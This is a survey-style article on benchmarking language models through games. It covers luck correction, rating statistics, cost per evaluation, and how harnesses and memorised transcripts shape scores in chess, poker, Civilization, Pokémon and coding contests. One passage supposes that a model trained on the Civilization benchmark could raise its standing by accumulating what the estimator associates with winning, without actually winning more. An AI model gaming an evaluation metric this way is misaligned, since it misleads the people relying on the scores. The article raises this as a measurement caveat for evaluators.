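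A method called AIVAT removes more of the luck by correcting for it inside each hand. It starts with a rough estimate of what every situation is worth to a player. When a new card appears, AIVAT compares the value of the resulting situation with the average value over all the cards that could have appeared, and subtracts the difference from the player's result. This lowers the result after a lucky card and raises it after an unlucky one. Poor estimates remove less of the noise, but the corrections still average out to zero over many hands, so they don't favour either player.

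AIVAT can also correct for a player's choices when the probabilities behind them are known, so it is particularly useful for matches against a fixed program. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test language models against a superhuman poker program, and reports that it reaches the same statistical significance with a tenth of the hands. When two language models play each other, neither one's exact strategy is known, so AIVAT can correct only for the cards.

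The interval formula assumes that games are independent, but a chess model that nearly always chooses the same move in the same position may play almost the same game repeatedly. If 100 games consist of 25 different games played four times each, they contain no more information than those 25. The interval around a score of 64% is then 45% to 83%, wider than the 55% to 73% that the formula gives for 100 games. Starting from varied opening positions helps reduce the repetition, and treating each group of related games as a single observation helps account for it when estimating the error.

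Game Arena's scheduling software overcounted in a similar way. It stops adding games between two models once their order looks settled, but in the two team games it counted every match as four results and so overestimated how certain the order was. In simulations of Word Association, a team game modelled on Codenames, 1.68% of the pairs it treated as settled were in the wrong order, compared with 0.26% when it counted each match once. The published ratings count each match once.

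### Draws, forfeits and cycles

Game Arena counts a draw as half a win and half a loss, as is common. This keeps the average score correct but loses some information. For example, 40 wins, 48 draws and 12 losses give the same 64% score as 64 wins and 36 losses. But the true interval for the record with draws is narrower, about 57% to 71%, because its individual results vary less. Extended versions of the Bradley-Terry model estimate the chance of a draw separately.

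Scoring a forfeit loses more information than scoring a draw, because a forfeit gets the same zero as a loss on the board. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation* distinguishes forfeits from losses by separately estimating how likely a model is to end a game early, through a timeout or repeated invalid moves, and how likely it is to win a game that ends properly. The framework was developed on about 38,000 matches covering 57 models and 30 games.

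Bradley-Terry assumes that strength is a single quantity, so if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, A must be stronger than C. It therefore cannot represent a cycle, however much data is available. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, all by the same margin, the model gives all three the same rating and wrongly predicts an even game for every pair.

That assumption is even weaker when one rating combines different games. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level in Game Arena's first combined table, at 247 and 243 points. Ratings that close would predict roughly even results in their direct matches, but the results depended on the game. Opus 5 won 54, drew one and lost 13 at checkers and three other board games, while Sol won all eight of their chess games and 118 of their 200 poker matches.

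### The standings in November 2026

When Game Arena added poker and Werewolf in February 2026, it ranked models separately for each game. Werewolf doesn't use Elo, and Kelly shows its results as an "Equilibrium Rating". A game between two hidden teams is hard to reduce to one model beating another, and a single rating also mixes skill at lying with skill at catching liars.

By November the platform had a combined ranking based on ten games: chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, Lines of Action, poker, Dark Hex, Bargaining, Word Association and the Coin Game. Werewolf was not included. The ranking covers 39 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, and 147,015 matches. A single Bradley-Terry fit uses all the matches, weighted so that each game has the same total influence. Without the weights, poker would count more than three times as much as chess because the models played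 it more often. Each 100-hand poker match enters the fit as one win, draw or loss, so the ranking does not reflect the margin of victory. *GENSTRAT* includes the margin by rating models in chips per game.

Two models play more matches when they are closer in strength. In chess, each pair can play up to 40 games, with each model playing White in 20, and in poker up to 200 matches. The software starts to lower the target number of matches once confidence about which model is better exceeds 95%. The target is 78% of the maximum at 98% confidence and 48% at 99%. Pairs within 40 rating points of each other played 95.6% of the maximum, while pairs at least 500 points apart played 15.5%.

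The error bars come from a bootstrap, a method that estimates chance variation by reusing the data. A program draws matches at random from the real results, allowing repeats, until it has a new set of the same size, and then calculates all the ratings again. After 500 such rounds, the middle 95% of a model's ratings form its interval. These are the top six in the combined ranking, with their places in three of the games:

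| Model | Combined rating | 95% interval | Chess | Dots and Boxes | Poker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416–432 | 1st | 39th | not rated |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354–368 | 5th | 5th | not rated |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349–364 | 8th | 1st | not rated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306–321 | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277–290 | 9th | 12th | 3rd |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 278 | 272–285 | 10th | 4th | not rated |

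Gemini 4 Carbon's first place is secure by this measure. Plomecka and colleagues also tried six other ways of combining the games, and Carbon, Argon, Fable 5.2 and Astra remained the top four in five of them. Leaving out any single game didn't change the top four. Second place is undecided, because Argon leads Fable 5.2 by only five points.

The data show which model is stronger in 693 of the 741 pairs, but in only 11 of the 38 pairs that are adjacent in the table. The interval for the difference between two models is about 20 points wide on average, so a gap of less than ten points is usually too small to interpret. The 11 models from 14th to 24th place span 34 points, and the best of them would have an expected score of 55% against the worst, so their exact order is unimportant for most purposes as well as uncertain.

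The ratings for single games are less precise because they are based on fewer matches. An earlier chess tournament on the platform had enough games to identify a leading group, but not a winner. Each of the 18 models played 40 games against every opponent, 680 in total, yet the top two finished 6.7 points apart, with an interval from −62 to +67. When the researchers tested the scheduling software on the 6,120 recorded games, 1,462 were enough to produce the same top five in every trial, but the runner-up came first in 77.5% of the trials.

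A model can also have a clear lead in the combined table and still be weak at a particular game. Carbon is 68 points ahead of Fable 5.2, which corresponds to an expected score of 60%. But in Dots and Boxes, where players take turns drawing lines to complete squares, Carbon has the lowest rating of any model, and its expected score against Fable 5.2 is less than 1%. Three of the top four models have no poker rating because the poker results date from early October. This probably matters less, since the 26 models with results in all ten games keep nearly the same order when ranked on their own.

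The error bars leave out one large source of uncertainty, the choice of opponents. When the table grew from 23 models to 39, GPT-5.5's rating fell from 311 points to 284, although neither the model nor its harness had changed. Its old and new error bars don't overlap. The rankings were more stable than the ratings, and only two of 105 pairs of unchanged entrants swapped places.

A simulation by Plomecka and colleagues found an even larger effect. They removed each model from the table and added it back under a schedule that gave it fewer lopsided matches. The three top models finished 61 to 71 points below their published ratings, although the published intervals for these models extend only about seven or eight points either way. Chance accounted for almost none of the drop. A model's advantage differs from game to game, so its combined rating depends on which matches supply most of the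 evidence, and a schedule of mostly close matches pulls the rating towards the middle.

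## Scoring long games before they end, and what an evaluation costs

Game Arena can base its ratings on so many matches because its games are short. A game of Civilization can take a day of computing and cost tens of dollars per model, yet it produces only one winner. In an eight-player game, an average player wins 12.5% of the time, or three or four games out of 28. A player twice as likely to win would still win four or fewer of the 28 about one time in seven.

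Evaluations of earlier game-playing programs had the same problem. In 2015, four professional poker players played 80,000 hands over seven days against a program called Claudico. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports that the program lost by more than nine big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand). Poker professionals consider that a huge margin, but the result was only on the edge of statistical significance.

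AIVAT corrects poker results for luck. Chen and colleagues took a different approach for Civilization V. They trained programs to estimate each player's chance of winning on every turn, and used these estimates to rate the models.

### How the estimates become a rating

In this benchmark, the language model sets strategy, and the game's built-in AI moves the units and runs the cities. Every turn, the model receives a written report on its cities, its armies, its rivals and everyone's progress towards victory. It chooses which of four kinds of victory to pursue (domination, science, culture or diplomacy) and picks technologies and policies. It also adjusts 34 numerical weights for priorities such as attack, expansion and gold, along with settings for its attitude to each rival.

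This arrangement makes the test feasible, because earlier studies found that language models perform poorly on the tactical side of Civilization. It also means a model's rating partly reflects how well it uses the controls. A model may correctly choose to attack but fail to predict what the built-in AI will do with an offence setting of 75.

Chen and colleagues tested seven models in 307 games, each model in two setups. Each game included up to six combinations of model and setup, with the built-in AI in the remaining seats, so the 307 games produced 1,674 individual performances. Another 244 games without language models, 194 of them played entirely by the built-in AI, brought the total to 551.

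They then built seven estimators, programs that predict the winner from the state of the game on a single turn. The simplest uses only each player's share of the total in-game score. The others use 23 measurements, including a player's cities, its votes in the World Congress and how many of the leader's technologies it lacks. The published ratings come from a small neural network that compares all the players in a game at once.

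A player's standing in a game is a weighted average of its estimated chances:

$$S_i=\frac{\sum_t w_t\,p_{i,t}}{\sum_t w_t}$$

Here $p_{i,t}$ is the estimated chance, on turn $t$, that player $i$ will win. The weight $w_t$ rises from 0 at the start of the game to 1 at the end, so late positions count most. Chen and colleagues divide each standing by the highest one in the same game and adjust for the civilization each player received. They then use a Bradley-Terry model to convert the results into Elo ratings, with the built-in AI set at 1500.

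A player can trail for most of a game and then win with a surprise science victory, so the winner doesn't always have the highest average standing. The winner's average was not the highest in 146 of the 551 games (26.5%), and Chen and colleagues corrected the standings in those games to put the winner first. The top ten stayed in the same order without the correction. The average measures how well a player holds a good position, which is only partly the same skill as winning.

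### How far to trust the estimates

Chen and colleagues tested the estimators on games left out of training. One of their measures was the AUC, the probability that an estimator rates a randomly chosen position of an eventual winner above one of an eventual loser. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The in-game score alone reached 0.825, and the neural network reached 0.865.

That is a modest gain on average, but the in-game score predicts only domination victories reasonably well. It predicts science, culture and diplomatic victories poorly, because the players who win them often don't lead on score. A benchmark that used the score as a shortcut would underrate anyone who played for those victories. The network kept most of its advantage in a harder test that separated games with language models from games without them, scoring 0.844 against 0.813.

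Chen and colleagues call this accuracy predictive validity, but the estimates predict only the outcome of the game in progress. The result supports using them to measure success at Civilization V. It is not evidence that a model that plays well would also make good decisions in a company or a ministry, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading the results that way.

To check construct validity, they also examined which measurements the estimators rely on. In a simple regression model, the largest influences were a technology gap behind the leader (coefficient −0.69), the player's share of the total score (+0.53) and a gap in policies (−0.44), all of which make sense. A larger share of the world's science output slightly lowered a player's estimated chances, which looks wrong, but science output overlaps so much with the other measurements that its separate effect is hard to interpret.

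Chen and colleagues shuffled one group of the neural network's input measurements at a time and recorded how much worse its predictions became. Shuffling growth, score or influence over other states made them a good deal worse, but shuffling current military measurements made little difference, even in games that ended in conquest. Chen and colleagues suggest that the in-game score already reflects military strength, and that measurements from a single turn miss the momentum of a campaign. If they are right about the second point, the standings may rank a model that is good at preparing for war too low.

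As a last check, on convergent validity, Chen and colleagues calculated a separate set of ratings from each of the seven estimators. The resulting rankings had a mean correlation of 0.925, where 1 would mean identical orders. The choice of estimator therefore seems to make little difference to the rankings, but this agreement is weaker evidence that the ratings are right. Six of the estimators learned from the same games using largely the same measurements, including the in-game score that the seventh relies on. If those games give a misleading picture of some strategy, all the estimators are likely to misjudge it in the same way. A more independent test would check whether ratings from one set of games predict the winners of a new set better than a simple count of past wins does.

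The estimates also lack AIVAT's guarantee, proved by Burch and colleagues, that a player can't improve its expected result by playing to suit the method. In the Civilization V benchmark, a player could in principle raise its standing without winning more often, by accumulating whatever the network associates with winning. Nothing suggests that the tested models did this, but it would become a concern if a lab trained a model to maximise the score. AIVAT would be hard to apply directly to Civilization because it requires the exact probabilities of chance events, which are easier to calculate for a shuffled deck of cards.

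### The ratings and the effect of briefings

No language model was clearly better than the built-in AI. Four combinations of model and setup had ratings statistically indistinguishable from its 1500: Kimi K2.5 (1503), Qwen 3.5 (1496) and MiniMax M2.5 (1491) with briefings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1497) without them. All these models are now well behind the frontier, so the ratings are a poor guide to what current models could do.

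To set a lower limit, Chen and colleagues added a null agent, which keeps every strategic setting at its baseline and chooses technologies and policies at random. It was rated 1339, 161 points below the built-in AI, which should therefore finish ahead of it about 72% of the time. The null agent does this well with almost no strategy because the same competent AI handles its cities and armies. This leaves a fairly narrow range in which to separate the models.

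In one of the two setups, the model read the full report. In the other, a cheaper model, GPT-OSS-120B, first summarised the details about cities, military forces and recent events, and the main model could tell it what to concentrate on.

Briefings raised Kimi's rating by 67 points and Qwen's by 75, but lowered Sonnet's by 99. Kimi with briefings should finish ahead of Kimi without them about 60% of the time, while Sonnet with briefings should finish ahead of Sonnet without them only 36% of the time. Which model ranked as the better strategist would therefore depend on whether a benchmark used briefings.

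The study doesn't establish why the effects differed. Kimi and Qwen often gave their helpers instructions, but so did Sonnet. Sonnet may have lost useful detail when a weaker model wrote its summaries. With the briefings, it also spent more of its game time pursuing a science victory, 77.6% compared with 65.0%. The two versions of Sonnet played in the same games and usually raced for the same victory, so each reduced the other's chances. Each version played only 28 games, so some of the 99-point difference could be due to chance.

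Estimating the chance of winning at every turn helps show whether a model abandoned a failing plan early or late, which a record of wins and losses would not. Most language models changed the type of victory they were pursuing two to six times per game, compared with almost 20 times for the built-in AI. The language models usually changed when their estimated chance of winning was already well below the average of 12.5%.

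### What one evaluation costs

Providers charge for language models by the token, a word or piece of a word, with separate prices for the text a model reads and the text it writes. The cost of rating a model is therefore

$$\text{cost}=\text{games}\times(\text{input tokens}\times\text{input price}+\text{output tokens}\times\text{output price})$$

where the token counts are averages per game. In the Civilization V study, Sonnet 4.5 without briefings read about 12.4 million tokens per game at $3 per million, which cost $37.25. It wrote about 0.95 million at $15 per million, which cost $14.27. That makes roughly $52 per game and $1,442 for its 28 games.

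Chen and colleagues added each player's games one at a time and recalculated its rating each time to see how many games a stable rating needs. Sonnet's rating settled within 20 games. Kimi's fluctuated until about 40 and settled after 50 to 60. Qwen's started near 1550, fell to about 1450 after 20 games and ended around 1425. At Sonnet's price, 20 to 60 games cost roughly $1,000 to $3,100 for one model in one setup. The lower figure is optimistic because Sonnet's record stops at 28 games, and its rating might have drifted later, as Qwen's did.

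The study cost an estimated $10,497 in model fees, excluding the computing needed to run the game itself. Sonnet's two setups accounted for 23% of the fees but only 3% of the individual performances, whereas GPT-OSS-120B without briefings cost 65 cents per game. Each of the 551 games took 24 hours on four processor cores, for a total of about 53,000 core-hours.

The estimate also leaves out discounts for repeated input, which can be large. In *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play ten modern board games, including Splendor and Ark Nova, and applied a lower price to text that the provider had already stored. GPT-5.6 Sol, run through OpenAI's Codex agent, used 31.9 million tokens per game on average and cost $18.34. At the full input price, the same tokens would have cost more than $127. Published costs from different studies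 are hard to compare unless the studies treat these discounts the same way.

The same model can also use very different numbers of tokens per game. Qwen3.8-Max cost an average of $14.98 per game in one harness and $47.99 in another. Token use even depends on how the game is described. In *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026), GPT-5 nano wrote about 7,250 tokens per move in ordinary tic-tac-toe and 15,500 when a story disguised the same game.

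Real-time games add another complication because the game continues while the model thinks. Swerdlow's *Brood War Bench* had AI agents play StarCraft: Brood War, in which players build bases and armies simultaneously. The benchmark consists of 171 matches, the number needed for 19 systems to play each other once. The top ten systems each cost between $0.42 and $21.07 per game.

In this evaluation, OpenAI's Astra cost $21.07 per game at its low reasoning setting and $10.54 at its extra-high setting, although more reasoning normally costs more. This is probably because it acted about twice as often at the low setting, and each new decision requires another exchange with the model. Astra also won all 18 of its games at extra-high and 14 of 18 at low, but a difference at least that large would occur about one time in ten between equally strong players. GPT-5.6 Sol won slightly fewer games at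 extra-high than at low. Swerdlow judged that all the agents played at beginner level.

The table compares costs in these studies. The figures for Brood War cover only the top ten systems.

| Study | Game | Games per model and setup | Cost per player per game | Total per model and setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Civilization V | 28–179 | $0.65–$52 | $95–$1,442 |
| Andrews and colleagues | Civilization VI | 1–8 | $31–$229 | at most about $1,800 |
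| Zhang and colleagues | Ten board games | 120 | $0.25–$113 | $110–$5,760 |
| Swerdlow | StarCraft: Brood War | 18 | $0.42–$21 | $8–$379 |

A chess puzzle that needs a single reply is far cheaper than a full game. If a model wrote 7,250 tokens to solve one, as GPT-5 nano did for a move in tic-tac-toe, the reply would cost 11 cents at Sonnet 4.5's output price. About 470 such puzzles would cost as much as one of Sonnet's games of Civilization V. The puzzle results would also be largely independent of each other, whereas each turn of a game depends on the turns before it. But puzzles can't show whether a model keeps to a plan for 300 turns, so they are only a substitute when the aim is to measure shorter reasoning.

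### Cheaper tests and their drawbacks

The obvious way to save money is to play fewer games. Epoch AI cut back its tests on Earthborne Rangers because of cost, which also limits most work on long games. Fewer games may still be enough to show broad differences between models, but not to rank models that are close in strength. If Chen and colleagues had stopped after Qwen's first few games, they would have overrated it by more than 100 points.

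Zhang and colleagues had each combination of model and harness play each board game 12 times. In Splendor, GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex finished ahead of 66.7% of its opponents, with a 95% interval from 40% to 91%. Averaging over all ten games is more precise, but the 480 matches cost about $18,200 at list prices. Even with that averaging, the interval for the difference between Sol's two harnesses extended about nine percentage points on either side of the estimate.

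Progress scores give more information per game, as long as the progress they measure is related to winning. Andrews and colleagues examined 13 measures in their Civilization VI games to see whether they varied more between models than between games played by the same model. Final scores, numbers of cities and economic output mostly did not. Models differed most clearly in how much of the map they had explored by turn 100, with differences between models accounting for an estimated 72% of the variation. That estimate comes from 19 games, and the result is no longer statistically significant after correcting for the 13 measures tested. Exploration could also be a stable habit that does little to help a model win.

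Some benchmarks score the decisions a model makes during a game. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) recorded how often models revised a losing plan, whether the revision helped, and how often they exceeded the game's budget. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini won almost equally often, at 74.2% and 74.7%, but after negative feedback o3 changed its plan 40% of the time and o3-mini only 24.5%. Once the games have been played, such measures add almost nothing to the cost of an evaluation, but they need careful interpretation. A model that exceeds the budget breaks the rules and forfeits the match, so overspending lowers the win rate by definition. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless treat the correlation of −0.95 they found between overspending and winning as a sign that good players manage resources well.

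A benchmark can also score only the start of a long game. Gemini 2.5 Pro took 406.5 hours, over two attempts, to complete a Pokémon game. *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues) covers Pokémon Blue only up to the first gym badge and counts the frames a model needs to get there. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 all earned the badge, so a pass/fail test would rate them equally, but they took 160,021, 283,474 and 477,140 frames respectively. The human record is about 40,435. A few bad moments can account for much of the difference between models. Opus 5, for example, lost a good deal of time because its whole team fainted twice.

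Tests that cover only a short segment of a game miss the delayed consequences that make long games interesting. A team of Pokémon that reaches the first badge quickly may be a poor choice for the rest of the game, but a test that ends at that badge can't show this. Starting from a saved position halfway through would test how the model handles later problems, but the model would then be continuing a plan it didn't make.

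In a related experiment, Fujinuma and colleagues asked agents to find the fastest sequence of button presses for a level of SuperTux, a platform game. Eight agents that built their own route finished in 1,844 to 2,405 frames. When all eleven agents started from a working run of 9,498 frames, the best result was 8,412. The existing run helped three weaker agents that couldn't finish the level on their own, but the other eight produced slower routes when they started from it. The amount of computing allowed for trials on each turn also affected the results more than the choice of model did, so limiting trials to save computing can change what the benchmark measures.

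Cheaper opponents make an evaluation less expensive without shortening the game. The built-in AI in Civilization has no token costs, and a fixed opponent makes results from different months easier to compare. But its strength may not suit the test. Zhang and colleagues entered a conventional search program in six matches of each of their board games. It finished ahead of 75% of its language-model opponents in Azul and none of them in Wingspan, so it would be a demanding opponent in Azul but nearly useless in Wingspan. Models can also learn a fixed opponent's weaknesses.

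The cheapest matches use no language model while the game is running. In LLM Skirmish, models write programs that fight each other in a real-time strategy game. Its five models played 100 matches each, and rerunning the saved programs can add thousands more at little expense. The extra matches give a precise estimate of how good each program is, but they add no new samples of the model's strategic decisions, because the model made those when it wrote the code.

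## How much of a score belongs to the model and how much to its harness

In the Civilization V study, briefings helped two models and hurt a third. Other help from a harness can affect scores far more. A harness may describe the board in text instead of showing a picture, list the legal moves, keep a record of earlier turns, provide tools or helper agents, or pause the game while the model thinks. A model may therefore score badly because it can't make out the board, or well because the harness did the planning.

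### The same models with and without help

Hu et al. measured the harness's effect by running the same models with and without a set of aids. Their *Lmgame-Bench* uses six well-known games. Four take place on a grid: Tetris, Candy Crush, the number puzzle 2048, and Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In Super Mario Bros., the score is how far Mario gets. In Ace Attorney, the player is a defence lawyer who must find contradictions in witnesses' testimony.

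Without the harness's perception and memory modules, a model receives a screenshot and replies with an action. The perception module gives the model a text version of the screen. For the grid games, it reads the position from the game's software and lists it, for example as "Box at (2,3)". For the other two games, OpenAI's o3 describes what is on the screen. The memory module records recent positions and moves, along with lessons from earlier mistakes. Because o3 also writes those lessons, a weak model's score with the full harness partly reflects o3's work.

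The table gives scores for six of the 13 models, first without the harness and then with it. Most are averages of three runs, but nearly all of o3's scores and all the Ace Attorney scores come from one run.

| Model | Sokoban | Candy Crush | Tetris | 2048 | Ace Attorney |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 → 8.0 | 106 → 647 | 31.0 → 42.0 | 128 → 128 | 8 → 16 |
| o4-mini | 1.3 → 5.3 | 111 → 487 | 15.0 → 25.3 | 98 → 121 | 2 → 4 |
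| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 → 4.3 | 177 → 416 | 12.3 → 23.3 | 121 → 117 | 8 → 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 → 2.3 | 126 → 484 | 13.0 → 16.3 | 114 → 113 | 3 → 7 |
| GPT-4o | 0 → 0 | 59 → 147 | 14.7 → 14.0 | 70 → 107 | 0 → 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 → 0 | 32 → 129 | 11.7 → 10.3 | 45 → 106 | 0 → 0 |
| Random play | 0 | 117 | 10.2 | 100 | 0 |

Among models that accept images, 60% of runs without the harness beat random play. With the harness, 86.7% did. The improvement was statistically significant in every game except Super Mario Bros., where scores varied widely from run to run.

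In Candy Crush, o3 scored below the random player when it worked from screenshots, and higher than any other model when it had the full harness. It probably did badly with screenshots because it couldn't read the board, rather than because it couldn't plan a few swaps ahead.

Hu et al. tested the aids separately in Sokoban. Memory alone left o4-mini's score at 1.3, while the text version of the board alone raised it to 5.3, as high as both together. With the harness, all nine reasoning models scored above zero, but the other four models stayed at zero even though they had the text board. With screenshots, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o had looked equally bad, because neither got far enough for a difference in planning to show.

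Memory helped more in 2048, where it raised Llama 4 Maverick's score from 45 to 98, still slightly below the 100 that random play scores. Hu et al. list repeated, uncorrected mistakes among the models' common faults, and the memory may have prevented some of these without the model learning anything about the game.

Scores under different hand-written prompts sometimes differed by more than the usual variation between runs. Hu et al. therefore used a program to search for a prompt that worked well on average across the models. This reduced the score differences between starting prompts by 34% to 64% in the game 2048.

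### Memorised testimony and links with other tests

Fans have posted transcripts of Ace Attorney online, so a model could get through a trial by recalling them. Hu et al. measured how closely the models' output matched these transcripts. Models with closer matches tended to score higher, which suggests that memory was helping. Hu et al. then replaced the characters' names, reworded the background and told the models to reason about the evidence. After these changes, closer matches no longer went with higher scores, and the new ranking followed the judged quality of the models' reasoning. This is good evidence that the original scores were contaminated, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from blocking recall, because the instruction to reason could have changed the ranking by itself.

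Researchers also tested whether the models remembered the first level of Super Mario Bros. by asking them to put shuffled frames in order. A few models did moderately well, but those models didn't tend to get further in the game.

Hu et al. compared eight models' rankings on the games with their rankings on 20 other benchmarks to find out what the games measure. The Sokoban rankings were similar to those in mathematics and coding, the Ace Attorney rankings to those on a language test, and the Tetris and 2048 rankings to those on pattern-recognition puzzles. These pairings are plausible, but with only eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and about five of the 100 comparisons between five games and 20 benchmarks would reach that by chance.

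Hu et al. also predicted how models would rank in each game from their scores in five areas: language, physics, vision, mathematics and coding. The predictions correlated with the actual rankings at 0.93 for Sokoban and only 0.25 for 2048. Each formula has six numbers (five weights and a constant) fitted to eight models, so a close fit would be unsurprising even if the areas had little to do with the game.

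### Knowing what to do and doing it

Even a model that reads the position correctly and can identify the right move may play a different one. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2024) called this the "knowing-doing gap" in *BALROG*, where they had models play NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master. Some models left the dungeon shortly after starting, which ends the game at once, and others died from eating rotten food. When the researchers asked about these actions in a separate conversation, the models correctly said both were deadly. The best model, o1-preview, got through about 1.5% of the game on average.

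The harness can contribute to this gap. The 2024 models saw only the last 16 observations, and some played worse when the harness added a picture to the written description. GPT-4o's average progress across the suite fell from 32.3% to 22.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 21.0% with text alone and 25.8% with pictures, but most of the difference comes from a game that has no pictures, where it scored zero on text because Google's safety filter blocked it. Without that game, its text average would be about 25%.

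In Super Mario Bros., Hu et al. found that a model would correctly plan to jump over a pipe with enough speed and height, then hold the jump for the wrong number of frames. Their harness pauses the game while the model thinks, so slow replies didn't cause the error. But the model saw only one image after each action ended. If that image showed Mario in mid-air, the model couldn't tell how high the jump had gone, so it had little chance to correct the next one.

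The gap was still visible in late 2025, in tests where models write programs to compete. The prompt in *CodeClash* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2025) suggested that models test changes before using them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 56% of rounds and GPT-5 in 50%, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 did so in only about one round in five. According to *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow up*, Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar slip in Pokémon Red when it walked past an item it would need much later to move boulders, then realised its mistake and went back.

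Chen (2026), in *How well can AI play Slay the Spire?*, reports that frontier models could barely beat this card-based adventure game a few months earlier but now win over 90% of games at the easiest setting and up to 20% at the hardest. Any remaining gap between what the models know and how they play doesn't keep them from winning a long game. But we can't tell from a win rate whether they lose the other games through ignorance or poor execution. Asking the models separately about the moves that lost them the game, as Paglieri and colleagues did, would help answer that.

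### The Pokémon runs

Pokémon Red and Blue are nearly identical versions of the same game, and they became an unofficial test of language models after Anthropic publicised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's progress in Red. By spring 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had got almost twice as far in Blue, using about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's 215,000. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokemon?* argues that these runs could not be compared, because the two models had different help:

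- **Screen:** Claude saw screenshots with a grid of coordinates. Gemini's screenshots had more detailed labels, and it also received a map in text, which helps a model that reads the screen badly.
- **Routes:** Claude could name a square on the screen and have a tool walk there. Gemini could consult a second copy of itself, which had instructions for a standard route-finding method. One commenter pointed out that this helper could plan a route halfway across a map that Gemini had already explored.
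- **Changes during play:** Joel Z, the independent developer behind the Gemini run, was still adjusting the harness as the game went on. He added the route-finding helper on April 14, and it got Gemini through a maze in the Rocket Hideout.

Joel Z said his project didn't show Gemini to be the better player. Another developer tried models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the same harness and found the differences between them fairly subtle. Without carefully designed aids, all the models struggled to leave the bedroom where the game begins.

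*Research Notes* also describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on one developer's harness. The developer added a tool that let the models permanently label places on the map. The benefits were immediate but small. For example, the model no longer forgot that it had already seen a Pokémon Center or got lost on the way in.

A harness can also change between runs of the same project. Claude's Pokémon project gave its models less help than similar projects did, which made it a popular measure of progress from one Claude model to the next. Opus 4.5 earned all eight badges but was stuck near the end of the game at 230,000 steps. Opus 4.7 later finished the game in far fewer steps. A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* notes that Opus 4.7 could queue many button presses in one step, and suspects that it needed more presses overall. *On getting unstuck* attributes the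 win to gradual improvements in memory and spatial reasoning, and partly to tools such as saved screenshots. Finishing the game was still an advance, but the difference in step counts doesn't measure how large it was.

Results for other models are reported in different units. Gemini 3 Pro's completion is usually given as 173 hours, and GPT-5's as a number of steps. A run that takes more hours may simply have used a slower model or a harness that requires a decision after every button press. Later projects, including the PokéAgent Challenge, standardised the test to separate the model's contribution from the harness's. Fujinuma and colleagues count game frames, so putting several button presses into one step doesn't improve the score.

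The two most recent successes relied on their harnesses to very different degrees. Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, with no maps or navigation aids. qingze, in *I replicated the vision only Pokemon run Anthropic showcased*, confirmed that the model could do this but found that its reasoning used facts about the game that never appeared on screen. Even without maps, the model still had what it had learned in training. Jev, a decision model that isn't a language model, beat Pokémon Red in under a week by picking from a list of choices. Downing (2026), in *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red*, adds that Claude Opus 5 coached it when it got stuck. Much of the credit for that win belongs to Opus and to whatever drew up the list.

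### When the model writes the player

A model that writes a program to play the game doesn't need to see the board. The harness instead gives it a place to write and test code. Yang and colleagues had eight models write programs for six contests, including poker, tank combat and Core War, in which programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. Each tournament lasted 15 rounds. Before each round, a model had up to 30 turns to edit its program, and afterwards it received records of the games. Its only memory of earlier rounds was what it had written in its own files.

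Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall Elo rating at 1389, ahead of GPT-5 at 1360 and o3 at 1343. But it came fourth in poker and lost every round against a program written by a human expert.

The harness only let models type commands into a terminal. Yang and colleagues kept it minimal because richer harnesses are often tuned to particular models and benchmarks. To check whether this choice affected the results, they gave three models a harness with extra tools for browsing and searching code, and had them play against ranked lists of 58 and 264 human-written programs. The models' ranks changed by at most two places. Over 85% of their terminal commands already worked, so better tools had little to fix. But neither harness helped with the models' main weaknesses, which were interpreting game records and coming up with a strategy, so the test provides little evidence about how a harness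 that did would affect the results.

Giving a model more information doesn't necessarily raise its score either. In another test, Yang and colleagues let three models read their opponents' code in Core War. GPT-5 read the code in 12.8% of rounds, and its share of rounds won rose from 66.8% to 74.6%. Sonnet 4.5 read it in almost every round and won slightly less often than before. Reading may have used up some of the limited turns that the other models needed to improve their own programs.

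StarSkirmish gives a more current example. Models have one hour to write a program that plays StarCraft: Brood War, and they can practise against other programs during that time. Each model does this five times, and its score is based on the average of the five programs. In the first version, McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench*, found GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 effectively tied for first place. Less than three weeks later, McPheeters (2026), in *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*, found Astra clearly ahead of every other model, with Opus 5.5 in a close group behind GPT-6.1 Sol. The harness had changed, and so had much else:

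| | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The same one for every model | Each maker's own coding agent |
| Reasoning effort | High | Highest available |
| Opponents | Other models' programs, nine human-written programs and three demos | Ten human-written programs and three demos |
| Score | Elo rating converted to a scale from 0 to 100 | Percentage of games won |

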